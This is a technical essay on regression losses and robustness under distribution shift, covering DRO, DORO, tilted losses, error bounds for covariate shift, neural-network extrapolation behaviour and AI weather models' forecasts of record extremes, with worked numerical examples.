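### Reweighting that protects rare inputs

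Their own algorithm avoids the dependence on R by alternating between two steps. It first gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 to minimize the current line's weighted squared error, leaving out at most roughly a fraction η of the data. It then fits a new line by least squares with those weights.

On its own, this would resemble the trimming methods described earlier, which can discard valid leverage points. But the algorithm also constrains the weights so that the remaining examples keep about 1 − η of the original sum of squared inputs, in every direction if there are several inputs. The correct examples satisfy this constraint because the faults occur at random. In the example above, the rare inputs are 0.05% of the data but supply 83% of the sum of squares, so the algorithm must keep most of them. The faulty examples supply less than 2%. If both allowances are 10%, the first round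 drops every faulty outcome and a tenth of the rare examples, and the slope falls from 167 to 0.2. The second round brings it almost exactly to 0.

With enough data, the algorithm's root-mean-square error on correct outcomes is at most about ησ√log(1/η), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. No method can do better than about ησ. But this bound is on the average over the training inputs, so the error on a rare input can still be large. For η = 10% and σ = 1, the bound allows a mean squared error of about 0.02, ignoring constants, and an input that makes up 0.05% of the training data could have an error of nearly 7 without exceeding it. A version for sequential prediction comes closer to covering a shift. Its long-run error does not depend on R even if an adversary chooses each new input after seeing the earlier rounds. However, it must be shown the outcome, faulty or not, after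 every prediction.

The two-step algorithm can return a wrong line if a third or more of the outcomes are faulty. Chen and colleagues use a slower method for larger shares, up to the breakdown point of one half.

They also proved that the randomness of the faults is essential. Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs are 0 and 50 are 1, and the true slope is either 100 or −100. The outcomes at 0 contain no information about the slope. An adversary who chooses which 5% of outcomes to alter can reverse the sign of all 50 at the input 1, so a slope of 100 with faults produces the same data as a slope of −100 without them. Any method is wrong by at least 100 at that input in one of the two cases. The same problem arises with random faults if they can alter inputs as well as outcomes, because the adversary can then move examples from 0 to 1 and give them outcomes of the opposite sign.

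Consistent errors, like the mislabelled trucks, cause the same problem without an adversary if they affect a whole rare group. No choice of loss or weights can then recover the truth from the data.

### A single parameter that magnifies or suppresses large losses

Some methods let the user choose whether badly fitted examples should count for more or for less. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average of the losses f₁, …, f_N with

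(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t fᵢ)]

The gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(t fᵢ), where fᵢ is the example's loss. A positive t gives more weight to examples with large losses, and a negative t gives them less. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches 0, the largest single loss as t goes to infinity, and the smallest as t goes to negative infinity.

Applied to squared error in the example with 5% of outcomes at 100, measuring outcomes in hundreds so that the losses stay small, it gives these predictions:

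| t | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 0.04 | 0.7 | 5 | 17 | 29 | 50 |

A negative tilt is suitable when outcomes are faulty, and a positive tilt when they are valid and may become common. We can't tell from the losses alone which sign is right. A negative tilt can also be harder to optimize because it can create additional local minima, as redescending losses do, whereas a strongly convex loss remains strongly convex for any positive t.

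For data that contain both faults and neglected groups, the same researchers apply a negative tilt within each group, which reduces the weight of its worst-fitted examples, and a positive tilt across groups, which gives more weight to the groups the model serves badly. This requires group labels, which provide information that the residuals lack.

In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) bound the error that a negative tilt introduces when training and deployment data match. The tilted version of the true average loss always underestimates it, by at most |t|κ² if the mean squared loss is no more than κ². The gap between the true average and the tilted training loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√n if the tilt does too. A fixed negative tilt would keep understating rare losses however much data arrived.

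### Training for the worst plausible mix

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for a shift whose form is unknown. It chooses a set of distributions close to the training data and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: max over Q in the set of E_Q[loss(θ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In one common version the adversary may give any example up to 1/α times its usual weight, so the worst case is the average loss over the worst-fitted share α of the data. This average is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

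With α = 1/12, DRO can give outcomes that make up 5% of the training data up to 60% of the weight. Its constant prediction under squared error is then 50, which has an MSE of 2,500 whatever the share of outcomes at 100. The mean has an MSE of 475 if that share stays at 5% and 5,425 if it rises to 60%, so DRO more than halves the error after the shift but makes it about five times as large without one. If the outcomes of 100 were typing errors, DRO's squared error would be 2,500, compared with 25 for the mean and 0 for the median.

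Faulty data harms DRO because the method gives more weight to examples with large losses, and faulty examples usually have large losses. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for small uncertainty sets of a broad class, the worst-case weights rise in proportion to how far an example's loss exceeds the average.

They trace the conflict between DRO and robust statistics to the order of events. In DRO the statistician picks the parameters and an adversary then changes the environment, so the statistician prepares for the worst. In robust statistics the adversary has already corrupted the data, and the statistician can try to undo the damage by looking for a favourable reweighting. Absolute error itself has this optimistic form. Take squared error with a weight ωᵢ on each example, and choose the weights that make the total smallest, subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². The solution gives each example a weight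 inversely proportional to the size of its residual, and the minimum is

min Σ ωᵢrᵢ² = (MAE)²

Minimising over both the weights and the prediction therefore gives the median. Absolute error amounts to squared error with the most favourable weights allowed, while DRO uses the least favourable. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that choosing weights this optimistically is the opposite of a robust formulation, and that the case for doing so has rested on its resemblance to known robust methods. The terminology is also confusing, because Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that protect against outliers, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

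Losses with linear tails are also useful in DRO when the adversary moves data points by a limited average distance, ρ, instead of reweighting them. Under squared error, the worst case is then infinite, because the adversary can make the average error arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the points very far. Under absolute error in linear regression, if only the inputs can move, the worst case is the ordinary average error plus ρ times the size of the coefficients. This penalty discourages large coefficients, which would turn a small change in the input into a large change in the prediction.

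The size of DRO's set of distributions matters as much as its form. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss under the deployment distribution. For ordinary training, the bound grows with the distance between the training and deployment distributions. DRO replaces this with the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of its set, but adds a penalty that grows with the size of the set. Choosing the size well requires some knowledge of the shift. Their analysis favours DRO when the magnitude of the shift is known but its direction is not.

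### Trimming first, then preparing for the worst

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the two aims. They first showed the problem on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the largest losses and retrained, five times in all. DRO became accurate and stable when trained on the remaining 4,049 examples.

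That procedure removes difficult valid cases as readily as faulty ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the removed records were wrong. A second test is more convincing because it introduced known errors. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but badly damaged DRO.

Their method, DORO, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. Suppose 94% of outcomes are 0, 5% are a valid 100, and 1% are a faulty 1,000. DRO with α = 1/12 predicts 120, more than any valid outcome. DORO with ε = 1% drops the faulty values and predicts 50. If the thousands were valid and the hundreds faulty, DORO would still drop the thousands, so its prediction would depend on the faulty hundreds.

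The researchers compared the methods on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the target) and on CivilComments (online comments, with toxicity as the target). The table shows each model's test accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO (CVaR) | DORO (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
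| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO did best on all three, though on CivilComments its confidence interval overlaps DRO's. With a different form of DRO, trimming raised the CelebA figure by only 0.6 points. Zhai and colleagues chose the final models using validation data with group labels, so the table shows what DORO can achieve when someone already knows which groups to check. They found model selection without such labels very hard and left it as an open problem.

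The useful range of ε can be narrow. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell as trimming increased. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming 1% could in principle remove all of it.

The theory has a similar limit. Zhai and colleagues proved that the average loss in the worst group is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² bounds the mean squared loss and α is the smallest group's share. For CelebA at ε = 0.5%, the second term is about 27σ. But the average loss of a group with share α can't exceed σ/√α, which is 11σ here, so the guarantee adds nothing. It is informative only if ε is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share.

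*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian form of DRO. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that nobody has shown that DORO's algorithm minimises its objective. They also criticise a method that handles faulty data by enlarging the set of plausible distributions. As the expected shift shrinks to zero, that method concentrates on the examples with the largest losses, although faulty data are a reason to give those examples less weight.

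Their alternative treats the two problems separately. It uses the version of DRO in which data points move, so preparing for the shift becomes a penalty on the coefficients. Each step also needs an average over the training inputs, and the method uses a robust estimate of that average to deal with faults. For losses with linear tails, such as absolute error, they prove that the result's worst-case loss is within a constant times ‖w‖s√ε of the best possible. Here ‖w‖ is the size of the best coefficients, s bounds the standard deviation of the inputs in any direction, and ε is the share of examples that an adversary may replace entirely.

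This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Chen and colleagues. In their example, 5% of the inputs are 1, the rest are 0, and the slope is 100 or −100. The inputs have a standard deviation of 0.22, and with ε = 5% the allowance is about 100 × 0.22 × 0.22, or 5, before the constant. A model that predicts 0 everywhere has an average absolute error of exactly 5 on the training mix, so a method can meet the guarantee on that mix and still ignore the rare input.

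## What happens on inputs that first appear after deployment?

The delivery firm's first island order is unlike any input in the model's training data. Its effect on the error score depends on what the model predicts for such inputs and how the score weights large errors.

### One large error in a deployment score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and each is off by 1 minute, so that MAE and MSE are both 1. If one of those errors grows to 100 minutes, the scores become

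MAE = (999 × 1 + 100)/1,000 = 1.099

MSE = (999 × 1 + 10,000)/1,000 = 10.999

The single bad prediction accounts for 9% of the total absolute error and 91% of the total squared error. A second model that is off by 2 minutes every time has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4, which makes it worse than the first model on MAE but better on MSE. The second model has the lower MSE once the large error exceeds 55 minutes, but that error would have to exceed 1,001 minutes for it to have the lower MAE.

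Which model is better depends on the consequences of its errors. If the firm refunds customers a fixed amount per minute of error, it pays for 1,099 minutes with the first model and 2,000 with the rival, so absolute error ranks them correctly. Now suppose that each error is a delay during which a van blocks a loading bay, and that another van arrives every minute. A van that arrives t minutes into a delay of m minutes waits m − t minutes, so the total wait for that delay is about m²/2. The first model then causes about 5,500 van-minutes of waiting and the rival 2,000, so squared error ranks them correctly. Neither score fits if any delay over 30 minutes spoils a shipment of vaccine. In that case the firm should count the delays over 30 minutes, because a delay of 100 minutes is no worse than one of 40.

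Squared error is more sensitive than absolute error to rare failures, but it is also harder to measure. If one input in 1,000 produces an error of 100 and the rest produce an error of 1, the true MAE is about 1.1 and the true MSE is about 11. A random test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare failures, in which case both scores are 1. At that size, the standard error is 0.1 for the measured MAE and 10 for the measured MSE. With 100,000 test examples, these fall to 0.01 and 1.

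The ranking can also change if the bad input becomes more common. If its share of the inputs is w, the first model's MAE is 1 + 99w, which passes the other model's MAE of 2 when w reaches about 1%, ten times its original share.

### Limits based on how common each input becomes

Two inequalities limit how much a shift of this kind can raise the error. Let a(x) be the model's average absolute error at input x. Covariate shift leaves it unchanged. Write ρ(x) for the ratio p_use(x)/p_train(x), called the density ratio. The identity behind importance weighting then gives

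MAE_use = E_train[ρ(x) a(x)]

If no input becomes more than B times as common, replacing ρ(x) with B can only make the right-hand side larger, so

MAE_use ≤ B × MAE_train

The same argument works for MSE. The error reaches the limit when the model makes errors only on the inputs whose share grows most. In the earlier flood example, flooded trips become 12 times as common. A model that always predicts 0 makes all its errors on those trips, so its MAE also rises 12-fold, from 5 to 60.

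For models with more evenly spread errors, this limit can be far too high, because it treats every input as if it had become B times as common. A second inequality uses the whole pattern of ratios. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

MAE_use ≤ √E_train[ρ²] × √E_train[a²]

As Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, note, E_train[ρ²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two input distributions. It is zero when they are identical. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, E_train[a²] is at most the training MSE. Therefore

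MAE_use ≤ √(1 + χ²) × RMSE_train

where RMSE is the square root of MSE. In the flood example the ratios are 12 and 0.42, so 1 + χ² is 0.05 × 12² + 0.95 × 0.42², or 7.37, and its square root is 2.71.

| Constant prediction | Training MAE | Training RMSE | Density-ratio limit | Chi-squared limit | Actual MAE after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22.4 | 60 | 60.7 | 60 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 21.8 | 114 | 59.2 | 59 |

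The chi-squared limit is a reason to care about squared error in training even if the firm will judge the model on absolute error. A low RMSE rules out large errors on a few inputs that a shift could make common. If χ² = 3, the factor is 2, and the limit for the model with one error of 100 is 2 × 3.32, or 6.6 minutes. A shift of this size can nearly reach that limit by raising the bad input's share from 0.1% to 5.6%, which brings the MAE to 6.5. The rival's limit is 4, and its MAE stays at 2 under any mix of these inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses the same inequality to show that an event's probability after a shift is at most √(1 + χ²) times the square root of its old probability. With χ² = 3, an event with a probability of 0.1% in training can rise to at most 6.3%.

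The chi-squared limit can also hold when B is infinite. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the inputs in use have the same centre but a standard deviation of s. For any s above 1, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, so the first inequality gives no protection. The second has the factor

√(1 + χ²) = 1/√(s√(2 − s²))

which is 1.06 for s = 1.2 and 1.89 for s = 1.4. From s = 1.42 upwards it is infinite too, so a moderate widening of the inputs is enough to exhaust this limit.

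Ma and colleagues also studied training under such shifts, using kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on functions that are not smooth. If the density ratio has a known limit B, the unweighted method improves with more data at nearly the best possible rate, provided the penalty is chosen to suit B. The best penalty is smaller when B is larger. If the ratio has no known limit but χ² is finite, they weight the examples by the ratio and cap the largest weights.

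All these results are useful only when B or χ² is not too large. A policy that searches for inputs with overestimated rewards can make both very large, because it makes the inputs with the largest errors common.

### Inputs that had no chance of appearing in training

The island order had zero probability in training, so calculating its density ratio would require dividing by zero. Its error also contributes nothing to the training average. A model could fit every city delivery perfectly and still be wrong by an hour, or a day, on the island. Its training error would be zero, and so would any multiple of that error, regardless of how wrong the model was on the island.

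Researchers usually rule out such inputs by assumption. Wang, Xing and Xu (2026), in *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift*, require that every region of inputs with positive probability in deployment also has positive probability in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains that the training distribution does not determine how outcomes relate to inputs outside the region it covers, so a bound that compares the training and deployment relations has no definite value there.

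A weaker limit survives if the errors themselves have a maximum size, M. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) gives it in the form

MSE_use ≤ MSE_train + M² × TV

where TV adds up the absolute differences between the two input distributions. If 1% of the firm's orders now go to the island, TV is 0.02, since the island has gained one percentage point and other addresses have lost one. With errors of at most 100 minutes, the MSE can rise by at most 200. The same argument limits the rise in MAE to 2. This requires no density ratio, but it does require a maximum error on inputs nobody has seen. A classifier whose outputs are probabilities has one automatically, whereas a model that predicts delivery times may not.

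### When a little probability moves a long way

Another approach measures how far the new cases are from the old ones. The type-1 Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. It is finite for many shifts to inputs that never occurred in training.

Suppose the absolute error can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases. Pair each training case with the case in use to which its probability moves, at distance d. If the residual in training is r, the absolute error in use is at most |r| + Ld. Averaging over the pairs gives

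MAE_use ≤ MAE_train + L × W

For squared error, the corresponding quantity is

(|r| + Ld)² = r² + 2L|r|d + L²d²

and its last term depends on the average squared distance, which W does not limit. This is why squared error had an infinite worst case in the earlier version of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that moves data points. To see the effect, start with a model that makes no errors in training, let L be 1, and move a share of the cases so that each moved case acquires an error equal to the distance.

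| Share of cases moved | Distance | W | MAE after the move | MSE after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Bounding MSE requires the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance. Its values in the table are 3.2, 10 and 100.

The 2026 analysis of DRO by Li and colleagues includes a bound for ordinary training, which limits how far the loss in use can exceed the best achievable there. The bound has the form L × W, plus a term for limited data and for any difference between the best achievable losses in the two settings. It applies to any loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance. Li and colleagues give an example in which the excess loss grows in proportion to W, so no better general dependence on W is possible. Squared error satisfies this condition on the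 loss only if the residuals and distances are bounded.

Robust satisficing is an alternative to DRO that reduces the multiplier L rather than the distance term. The user sets an acceptable loss, and the method looks for the model whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away. A higher acceptable loss allows a lower multiplier, but the model may then perform worse if no shift occurs. In Li and colleagues' analysis, robust satisficing can do better than DRO when the user knows the direction of a shift but badly underestimates its size.

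Training data alone do not show how large L is outside the region they cover. In the earlier example with a rare input at −1, absolute error produced a line whose slope was wrong by 7, so each unit of change in the input could add 7 to the error. For a neural network, the corresponding number depends on how the network behaves far from its training data, and experiments have found two different patterns.

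### Networks that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that many networks give increasingly similar predictions as their inputs become less familiar. The predictions approach the best constant, which is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error this is the mean training outcome, and for cross-entropy it is the share of each class in the training labels. A network trained on Gaussian likelihood outputs a mean and a standard deviation, so its best constant is the mean and standard deviation of the training outcomes.

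The researchers trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on altered or different data, such as sketches of objects the models had seen only in photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could only guess, and a score of 1 means it was always right. As this score rose, predictions generally moved closer to the best constant, under all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Under Gaussian likelihood, the predicted standard deviation grew with the shift, so not all outputs were shrinking towards zero.

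The evidence is less direct for ordinary regression with squared error. Kang and colleagues used squared error to train networks that predicted rewards for different choices, and Gaussian likelihood for continuous outcomes such as age. In the Amazon reviews dataset, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Models are often less confident on examples they get wrong, so this selection may have exaggerated the drift on that dataset.

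Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. One explanation of how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs is that, after training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, and the features of training examples lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs align with them less well, so the multiplication produces smaller numbers. The effect builds up from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases.

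Suppose a model's last layer takes two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and predicts delivery time as 12 + 10φ₁, giving φ₂ a weight of zero. A training example with features (0.2, 0) gets a prediction of 14. An unfamiliar input with features (0.02, 0.2) has a slightly longer feature vector, but its prediction is 12.2 because the vector points mostly along φ₂.

Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation on rotated handwritten digits and small photographs with added noise. The weighted features shrank in the later layers, and when they set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the best constant. They found similar shrinkage in a larger model trained on ImageNet photographs. They also proved, for a simplified class of deep networks, that features outside a very narrow set of directions lead to small outputs. In that setting, the final bias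 depends only on the training examples that the network classifies with the least margin. It matches the best constant if the mix of classes among those examples resembles that of the whole training set.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reaches a related result for networks that learn one task after another. The result covers the late phase of training, when the features of each class gather around a single point. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the features of inputs from classes outside the current training data eventually go to zero, and the average output for such a class gives every known class equal probability.

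### Would absolute error lead to the median?

A network trained on absolute error would plausibly drift towards the median of its training targets on new inputs, but Kang and colleagues did not test this loss, and their mechanism does not guarantee the result.

Suppose a model's last layer predicts the outcome y as b + w·φ, where φ is the vector of features, w the weights and b the bias. Minimizing squared error sets b to the mean of y minus the mean of w·φ over the training examples, so b is the mean of y if the features average zero. Minimizing absolute error sets b to the median of y − w·φ over those examples, which can differ from the median of y.

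When a network fits its training data perfectly, every residual is zero, and b is again the mean outcome minus the average of w·φ, whichever loss the developer used. For delivery times of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 114 minutes, b would be 32, the mean, if the features averaged zero, even after training on absolute error. It would be 12, the median, if w·φ were zero on the middle delivery. Drift towards the median is therefore plausible, particularly when a network fits its data loosely, but an experiment is needed to test it.

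Either constant can be badly wrong. If the island delivery takes 90 minutes, falling back to 32 gives an error of 58 minutes, and falling back to 12 gives an error of 78 minutes.

### Choosing a loss so that the fallback is cautious

If a network tends to fall back on a known constant, its developer can try to make that constant a safe choice. Kang and colleagues tested this with a system that could either classify an image or abstain. A correct classification earned a reward of 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0, so classifying has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%.

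They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option and had the system take the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any particular class is

(1 × 1 + 9 × (−4))/10 = −3.5

and the reward for abstaining is always 0. A network that falls back on these averages will abstain. As the images became less familiar, the system did abstain more often. A standard classifier trained on cross-entropy almost never did, because its fallback is the mix of classes in the training labels and abstaining is never the correct label.

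Across four datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward predictor did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones. Its rewards were fairly close to those of a third system that used labelled examples from the shifted data to adjust its confidence. However, the reward predictor had an advantage over the standard classifier, which had no information about the payoffs. A developer could also give a classifier a rule to abstain below 80% confidence, which the third system in effect followed.

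The caution depends on the payoffs as well as the loss function. If the reward for a wrong answer were only −0.05, the average reward for choosing a class would be 0.055, and the fallback would be to guess. If the reward were 100 for a correct answer and still −4 for a wrong one, the average would be 6.4 but the median would still be −4, so falling back on the mean would favour guessing, while falling back on the median would favour abstaining.

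### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues found two clear exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the best constant. An attacker chooses changes that the weights respond to strongly, so the mechanism works in reverse.

The other exception occurred without an attacker, in a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, the model predicted higher ages, further from the constant. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus exaggerate a familiar signal, and the network may respond strongly.

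An unfamiliarity score near 1 does not show that a network will fall back on its constant or predict poorly. For example, if a test set contains only one kind of example from the training data, a classifier can easily tell the two sets apart, even though the model may handle those examples well.

### Networks that continue in a straight line

Networks with few inputs and no limit on their output behave differently. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so if the input keeps moving in any one direction, the prediction eventually follows a straight line, whatever loss the developer used.

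Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a network's predictions can become nearly linear almost as soon as an input leaves the training range. They trained networks with squared error on simple curved functions of one, two or eight inputs, then followed the predictions outwards along thousands of random directions. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction, and more than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved that, for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, the slope in any direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin. Kim (2025) studied a similar idealised setting in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* and found that predictions for new inputs very close to the origin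 can instead follow a quadratic curve.

Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true relation is linear and the training data determine it. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to positive values, extrapolation became much worse.

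Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network follows roughly the tangent, 6x − 9, so its error is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

At x = 6 it predicts 27 instead of 36. At x = 13 the absolute error is 100, so one such input plus 999 inputs with errors of 1 would reproduce the scores at the start of this section. The absolute error grows with the square of the distance beyond the training range, and the squared error grows with the fourth power of that distance.

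The smoother GELU function, common in language models, does not prevent this growth. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on the same curve, and it predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Networks built from the sigmoid function, whose output has upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The best constant prediction is 3, the mean of x² over inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, so a network's predictions can be bounded without drifting to the training mean.

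*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports the same contrast in a practical problem, predicting how soil settles under a load. Three networks learned from the first two years of data and predicted up to year ten. All three had a training RMSE of about 2 to 3 mm, but their errors on the later years were much larger. The ReLU network continued upwards in a straight line and had an RMSE of 104 mm, while the networks using sigmoid and the similar tanh function levelled off too early and had an RMSE of 32 mm.

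### What decides between the two patterns

A network's behaviour on new inputs seems to depend on both its design and the number of input variables. Rocha and colleagues restrict the straight-line result to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They accept that predictions drift towards a constant for high-dimensional inputs, but they used a single input variable in their measurements and did not retest this.

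Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes most of the information about how large they were. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that if an infinitely wide network has at least one such layer and is trained to convergence with squared error, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a finite limit for every input. Without normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. On small problems with one input, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of the normalised networks levelled off.

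They then trained networks on nine measurements of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested the networks on larger proteins. Here R² is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the outcomes.

| Model | R² on proteins like those in training | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation in every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
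| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Normalisation reduced the network's MSE on larger proteins by about 28%. The unnormalised network made more extreme predictions, and MSE is especially sensitive to those. But normalisation does not help in every case. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a network that levels off will be wrong if the true relation continues in a straight line.

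Normalisation cannot fully explain the drift that Kang and colleagues observed, because features shrank similarly in networks with and without it. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions also matters. Their proof of unlimited growth relies on training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, and in very high dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has yet established a rule that predicts which pattern a given network will follow.

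The two patterns call for different precautions. Predictions that grow in a straight line can reach absurd values that a simple range check would catch. Rocha and colleagues argue that predictions that fall back to a constant may be more dangerous because they look plausible. An ordinary-looking forecast doesn't help when the outcome itself is unprecedented, as in record-breaking weather.

The effect of the training loss also depends on how the model extrapolates. Suppose deliveries take 1 minute per kilometre on four trips in five, and 6 minutes per kilometre on the rest because of floods. The mean time is 2 minutes per kilometre and the median is 1. At 10 kilometres, the edge of the training data, a model trained on squared error predicts the mean, 20 minutes, and one trained on absolute error predicts the median, 10 minutes. If both continue in a straight line, they predict 200 and 100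 minutes at 100 kilometres, so the gap grows from 10 minutes to 100. If both instead predict constants beyond the training data, the gap stays the same at any greater distance.

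## How did weather models trained on each loss handle record-breaking weather?

Weather forecasting allows a natural comparison between squared and absolute error. Several groups have trained neural networks on about forty years of past weather, and some now produce forecasts every day, including on days that break local records. Google DeepMind trained the model in *GraphCast* (2022) to minimise squared error, while Huawei trained Pangu-Weather and Microsoft trained Aurora to minimise absolute error. Public archives hold forecasts for the same places and dates from all three, and from a physics-based model, which solves equations for the atmosphere and has no training loss.

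Models trained on squared error learn to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, while those trained on absolute error learn to forecast the median. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a town with winds of 30 m/s, and the wind will be 10 m/s if it misses. The mean is 16 m/s and the median is 10 m/s. Neither forecast would break a record of 25 m/s, but the median is lower. If the loss were the main influence, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, which were trained on absolute error, should forecast fewer records than GraphCast, which was trained on squared error, at least where outcomes have a long tail on the extreme side.

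The three models also differ in design and training data, so any difference in their results could come from those instead of the loss. GraphCast's training loss covers 12 successive steps, or three days of weather. Pangu-Weather consists of separate networks for 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and it chains their forecasts to predict further ahead. Aurora's training data is more varied.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

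*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) changed only the training data. It retrained FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, after removing every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the training data, so a control version lost the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. The study trained 25 networks, using five training sets with five random starts each, and tested them on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

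The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began after the storm had passed the 988-hectopascal threshold, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the range in its training data. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather, so an average error score would not have revealed the problem.

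Training on strong storms from other regions helped the network predict strong storms in a region where it had seen none. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network could still predict some category 5 storms there. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics were in every training set but did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

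Sun and colleagues point out that a weighted loss can help a model learn rare events in the training data but cannot help with events that are absent from it. The same applies to the choice between squared and absolute error.

### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on a much larger set of events. For each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in every 0.25-degree grid cell worldwide. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that supplied most of the AI models' training data. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because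 it covers many cells.

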